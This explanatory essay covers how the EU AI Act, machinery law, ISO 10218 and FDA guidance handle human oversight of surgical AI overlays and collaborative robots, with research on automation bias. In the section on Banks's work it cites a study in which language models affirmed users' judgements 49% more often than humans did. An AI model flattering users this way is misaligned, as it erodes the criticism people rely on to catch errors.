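Under Article 14, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Clauses (a) to (e) of the article's fourth paragraph list what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here are for an AI overlay that proposes incisions.

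| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example for a surgical overlay |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that smoke and blood make the overlay less reliable |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Recognise that a clear outline can make a doubtful incision look right |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether green means "safe to cut" or only "no artery detected" |
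| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Switch the overlay off or cut somewhere else |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt a moving instrument without tearing the tissue it holds |

Clause (b) specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations. It describes automation bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output. This is broader than the psychologists' definition of a commission or omission error. A surgeon who accepts a correct overlay without looking at the anatomy has relied on it automatically but made no error.

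The last two clauses are harder to satisfy for a robot than for office software. A surgeon can't reverse an incision the way a bank can reverse a loan decision, so the surgeon must be able to disregard the advice before the movement starts. Halting a robot is not always safe either, for example when its arm is holding a heavy housing above someone's hands.

All five clauses concern what overseers are able to do, and none sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that they must catch. A system could fully satisfy clause (d) even if a surgeon who is free to reject any overlay never rejects one.

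### What the maker builds and what the employer does

Under Article 14, the maker can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user's organisation to carry out, or do both. Article 13 requires the maker to describe these measures in the instructions, along with the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it.

Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a factory. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the maker. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

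For the surgical overlay, the maker would therefore supply the off switch and explain when the overlay tends to fail. The hospital would have to make sure that surgeons know this and have the authority to act on it. A worker with a stop button has little authority if the supervisor complains each time the line stops.

The Act doesn't specify what the training should contain, so a hospital might argue that a slide presentation about automation bias is enough. But experiments with process-control simulators suggest that trainees need practice with several kinds of AI error, because practice with one kind did not prepare participants for another.

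Article 4 covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. After the Omnibus, organisations only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers relaxed the duty because they considered it a burden on companies, especially small ones.

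### When a cobot counts as high-risk

AI in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is either a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the law on that type of product requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The Omnibus changed the first condition. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, performance or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

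For cobots, the second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation. It requires an outside assessment for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, but not for every industrial robot. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a model that stops learning before the robot is sold.

At the gearbox bench, the rules would probably work out as follows:

| AI system | Safety component? | High-risk? |
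|---|---|---|
| Camera model that slows the arm when a hand comes near | Yes | Yes, if the model counts as self-evolving |
| Headset that outlines the next bracket | No, if a wrong bracket can't hurt anyone | No |
| Planner that proposes paths, with separate limits on the arm's speed and force | Probably not | No |
| Headset that recommends bolts for a fixture holding a heavy housing | Probably, because the wrong bolt could drop the housing | Probably not, because giving this advice is not a protective function that needs outside assessment |
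| Software that rates each worker's performance | Not relevant | Yes, under a separate list of uses in employment |

The fourth system shows how AI that only advises can endanger someone and still fall outside the high-risk rules. Its maker could also argue that it isn't a safety component because the worker decides which bolt to use. That argument assumes that the worker will notice a wrong recommendation. The surgeons who judged still images accepted about 60% of the wrong overlays, so having a person make the decision is weak evidence that bad advice is harmless. If regulators accepted the argument, a maker could cite human oversight to avoid the requirement to support that oversight.

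The last system is instead high-risk because the Act lists uses of AI in employment, including monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly to these uses from December 2027. An employer who tracks how long people take to review AI output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, may therefore bring the tracking software under the Act, even if the AI giving the advice is not covered.

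### How the Omnibus changed the rules for machinery

Even the camera model will not fall directly under Article 14, because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a maker will in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act.

The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, together with the articles on quality management, records, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. Makers of AI safety components for cobots should therefore eventually face a version of Article 14. However, the list does not include Article 26, so the amendment does not require a matching version of the employer's duty to appoint overseers with competence, authority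 and support.

A 2009 EU directive on work equipment still requires employers to train workers adequately to use machines, including on the risks. That training should cover the risk of a robot arm trapping a hand, and arguably the risk of a headset recommending the wrong bolt, although the directive was not written with AI advice in mind.

Read literally, the change also has an odd result. The AI literacy duty applies to AI that is not high-risk, but it is not among the provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. An employer would therefore have this duty towards the worker who follows the green outlines, but not towards the technician who oversees the camera model that protects that worker's hands.

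The Machinery Regulation requires makers to fit most machines with an emergency stop. Where relevant, a machine designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must also communicate its planned actions, such as what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. This requirement resembles the first two levels of the transparency model from the convoy research. A motion preview with a short reason might meet it, but the maker would not have to show that operators can use the preview to spot a bad plan.

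The Omnibus lets member states permit tests of AI-enabled machinery in real conditions to check whether it meets the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. A cobot maker could plant harmless errors during such a test and count how many the workers catch.

### What ISO 10218 adds

ISO 10218, an international standard, sets more detailed engineering rules for industrial robots. One part covers robots and the other covers complete robot applications. The 2025 edition replaced one from 2011 and incorporated an earlier specification on robots that share a workspace with people. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe on its own becomes dangerous when it holds a blade. The standard is voluntary, and compliance gives a maker a legal presumption of meeting the EU's machinery requirements only if the European Commission has published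 a reference to the standard for that purpose.

One method in the standard is to keep a minimum distance between the person and the moving robot. If an arm approaches at 0.25 metres per second and needs 0.5 seconds to react and stop, it covers at most 0.125 metres in that time, while a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. The arm must therefore begin to stop when the person is about 0.93 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors. Another method is to limit the force and pressure of any contact.

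These protections work whether or not the worker is paying attention, so they prevent collisions better than asking the worker to stay alert. They offer less protection against bad advice, because an arm can operate within every limit on speed, force and distance while handing the worker a cracked bracket.

### Surgical robots in Europe and the United States

The Omnibus left medical devices under the AI Act's main rules, so Article 14 should apply directly to most surgical AI in Europe from August 2028. The Commission may still limit individual requirements where medical-device law already protects people at least as well.

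In the United States, makers must submit evidence about a surgical robot to the FDA before they can sell it. In September 2026 the agency published draft guidance on what these submissions should contain. The 50-page draft covers topics including response delays, instrument control, visualisation, software, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). According to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The draft excludes autonomous robots and those whose console is outside the operating room, though the FDA considers some of its recommendations relevant to them.

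Neither account mentions *human factors testing*, in which representative users try a device under realistic conditions so that the maker can find dangerous mistakes. Kelly's list of topics is not exhaustive, so the draft may still cover it. In May 2026, the FDA finalised separate guidance on human factors for all medical devices. Lenz (2026) writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that it had not always been clear which devices needed such tests. The Federal Register (2026) traces the agency's work on this back to a 2016 draft list of high-priority devices, which the FDA later replaced with a risk-based policy.

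The final version of the FDA's human factors guidance adds risk-based factors for makers to consider when deciding which category of human factors submission applies (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). How makers apply these factors could matter when a company adds AI to a navigation system such as TruDi, because the display can then be wrong in different ways, even though the icon, the screen and the surgeon's instrument may look the same as before.

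Human factors tests also tend to be small. FDA guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one surgeon in ten would overlook a misplaced icon, a test with 15 surgeons has a 79% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9^15). If the figure is one in fifty, the chance falls to 26%. The maker would also have to misplace the icon deliberately for the test to detect this problem at all.

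The public comments on the robot draft seem to have focused on matters other than human factors testing. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* that industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, wanted the guidance to be "more risk based and less prescriptive", according to Targeted News Service. Aligning the draft with other guidance could still strengthen its link to the human factors rules, whereas a less prescriptive text could leave more of the testing to the maker's judgement.

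On 2 and 3 December, the FDA held a workshop on the robots that the draft leaves out. Its goals were to understand users' experience and support the evaluation of benefits and risks, according to the agency's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). Users' experience is close to human factors, but the announcement proposes no test of whether surgeons notice a robot's errors. The FDA has already authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Robots with more autonomy are being developed, and Medmarc reports that another US health agency will grant up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some to treat strokes.

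The FDA has made guidance on surgical robots one of its priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even final guidance would be a nonbinding recommendation.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only with all four of the following:

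- *Causal power*: the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The AI Act deals most fully with causal power. Clauses (d) and (e) cover refusing and stopping, and Article 26 adds that overseers must have authority. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a factory robot, which might need a stop button or manual controls. They warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A stiff force guide comes close to being a pseudo-option if operators can resist it in theory but rarely have the strength or time.

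Clauses (a) and (c) support epistemic access, but an overseer can know a system's general limits without knowing whether it is wrong at a given moment. A surgeon may know that a navigation display can be several millimetres off but be unable to check it while the instrument's tip is behind bone. The convoy operators who received the commander's messages had an independent source of information, which Article 14 doesn't explicitly require.

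The law does much less to support overseers' self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Clause (b) helps overseers know that this can happen, but whether they can prevent it depends more on workload, breaks and the number of robots they watch. Article 26 covers these only through the general word "support". In the gauge experiments, people easily detected the same automation failures when they had nothing else to do.

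The Act has no direct rule on overseers' intentions. Most workers presumably don't want anyone to get hurt, but they also want to meet their targets. An employer could appoint a trained overseer with full authority and then pay a bonus for every gearbox finished early, even though accountability for speed did not reduce errors in the flight experiments by Skitka and colleagues.

Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions also sufficient for moral responsibility. If the display gave a surgeon no way to know where the instrument was, the surgeon lacked the knowledge required for moral responsibility for a bad outcome, even though a court might still hold the surgeon liable.

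The conditions are more useful for finding gaps than for measuring performance. Overseers can have more or less knowledge and attention, and the surgeons who caught some of the wrong overlays had some of both. A hospital would still have to count errors to learn whether its overseers have enough of each.

### Does a duty to be aware of bias achieve anything?

One criticism of clause (b) is that people who know about automation bias are still subject to it. The evidence mostly supports this. Instructions did not prevent the bias in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, and a warning alone did not stop most process-control trainees from following a false diagnosis. Awareness still has some effect, since a warning made people check more in the study by Kupfer and colleagues.

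The obvious reply is that clause (b) is one of several requirements. Article 14 requires an interface that allows effective oversight, and other articles require makers to manage risks, test their systems and achieve appropriate accuracy. Clause (b) itself also requires the maker to supply the system in a way that enables people to remain aware. A maker could meet this duty by having the surgeon give a judgement before the overlay appears, or by marking the images where the software is least reliable.

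The reply is correct about the text, but it doesn't show that the design duties will work. Cognitive forcing, for example, reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment but didn't come close to eliminating it. The Act also doesn't specify how a maker should show that oversight is effective. Until standards settle this, a warning in the manual and a tested interface could both appear to comply. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues want evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so, and fear that oversight otherwise legitimises flawed AI. For robots, this evidence could come from tests with planted errors, which researchers already use.

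### The people around the overseer

Banks (2026) accepts in *Humans-around-the-loop* that design matters but argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. In this account, professionals develop expertise through work with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by the decisions.

AI can weaken the first of these relationships. A system that appears certain gives professionals less reason to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. People who get used to this may tolerate less criticism from colleagues.

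This opinion article takes its examples from courts, hospitals and newsrooms, but its argument also fits some of the evidence from robotics. The participant who thought they were "analysing the puzzle wrong" when a robot misplaced a piece might have trusted what they saw if a colleague had agreed with them. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so a second person helps only if they look at the evidence instead of the first person's screen.

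The relationship with developers may be the most practical to improve. A worker might notice that the headset outlines the wrong bracket whenever the afternoon sun reaches the bench, a fault that a laboratory test could miss. Banks points to research in which professionals work with technologists to collect data, correct it and monitor models. Article 26 supports a narrow version of this by requiring organisations to inform the maker about risks and serious incidents. It does not require the maker to visit the factory, or the employer to give workers time to report a problem that has not yet hurt anyone.

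The people affected by a robot's movement may be standing next to it. A colleague at the neighbouring fixture could warn the operator before reaching into the arm's path, a movement no preview can show reliably. Surgical patients are unconscious during the operation, so they have to ask beforehand how the surgeon will use the AI and what happens if it is wrong. Article 14 treats these people as potential victims of the system's errors, while in Banks's account they can also help the overseer notice those errors.
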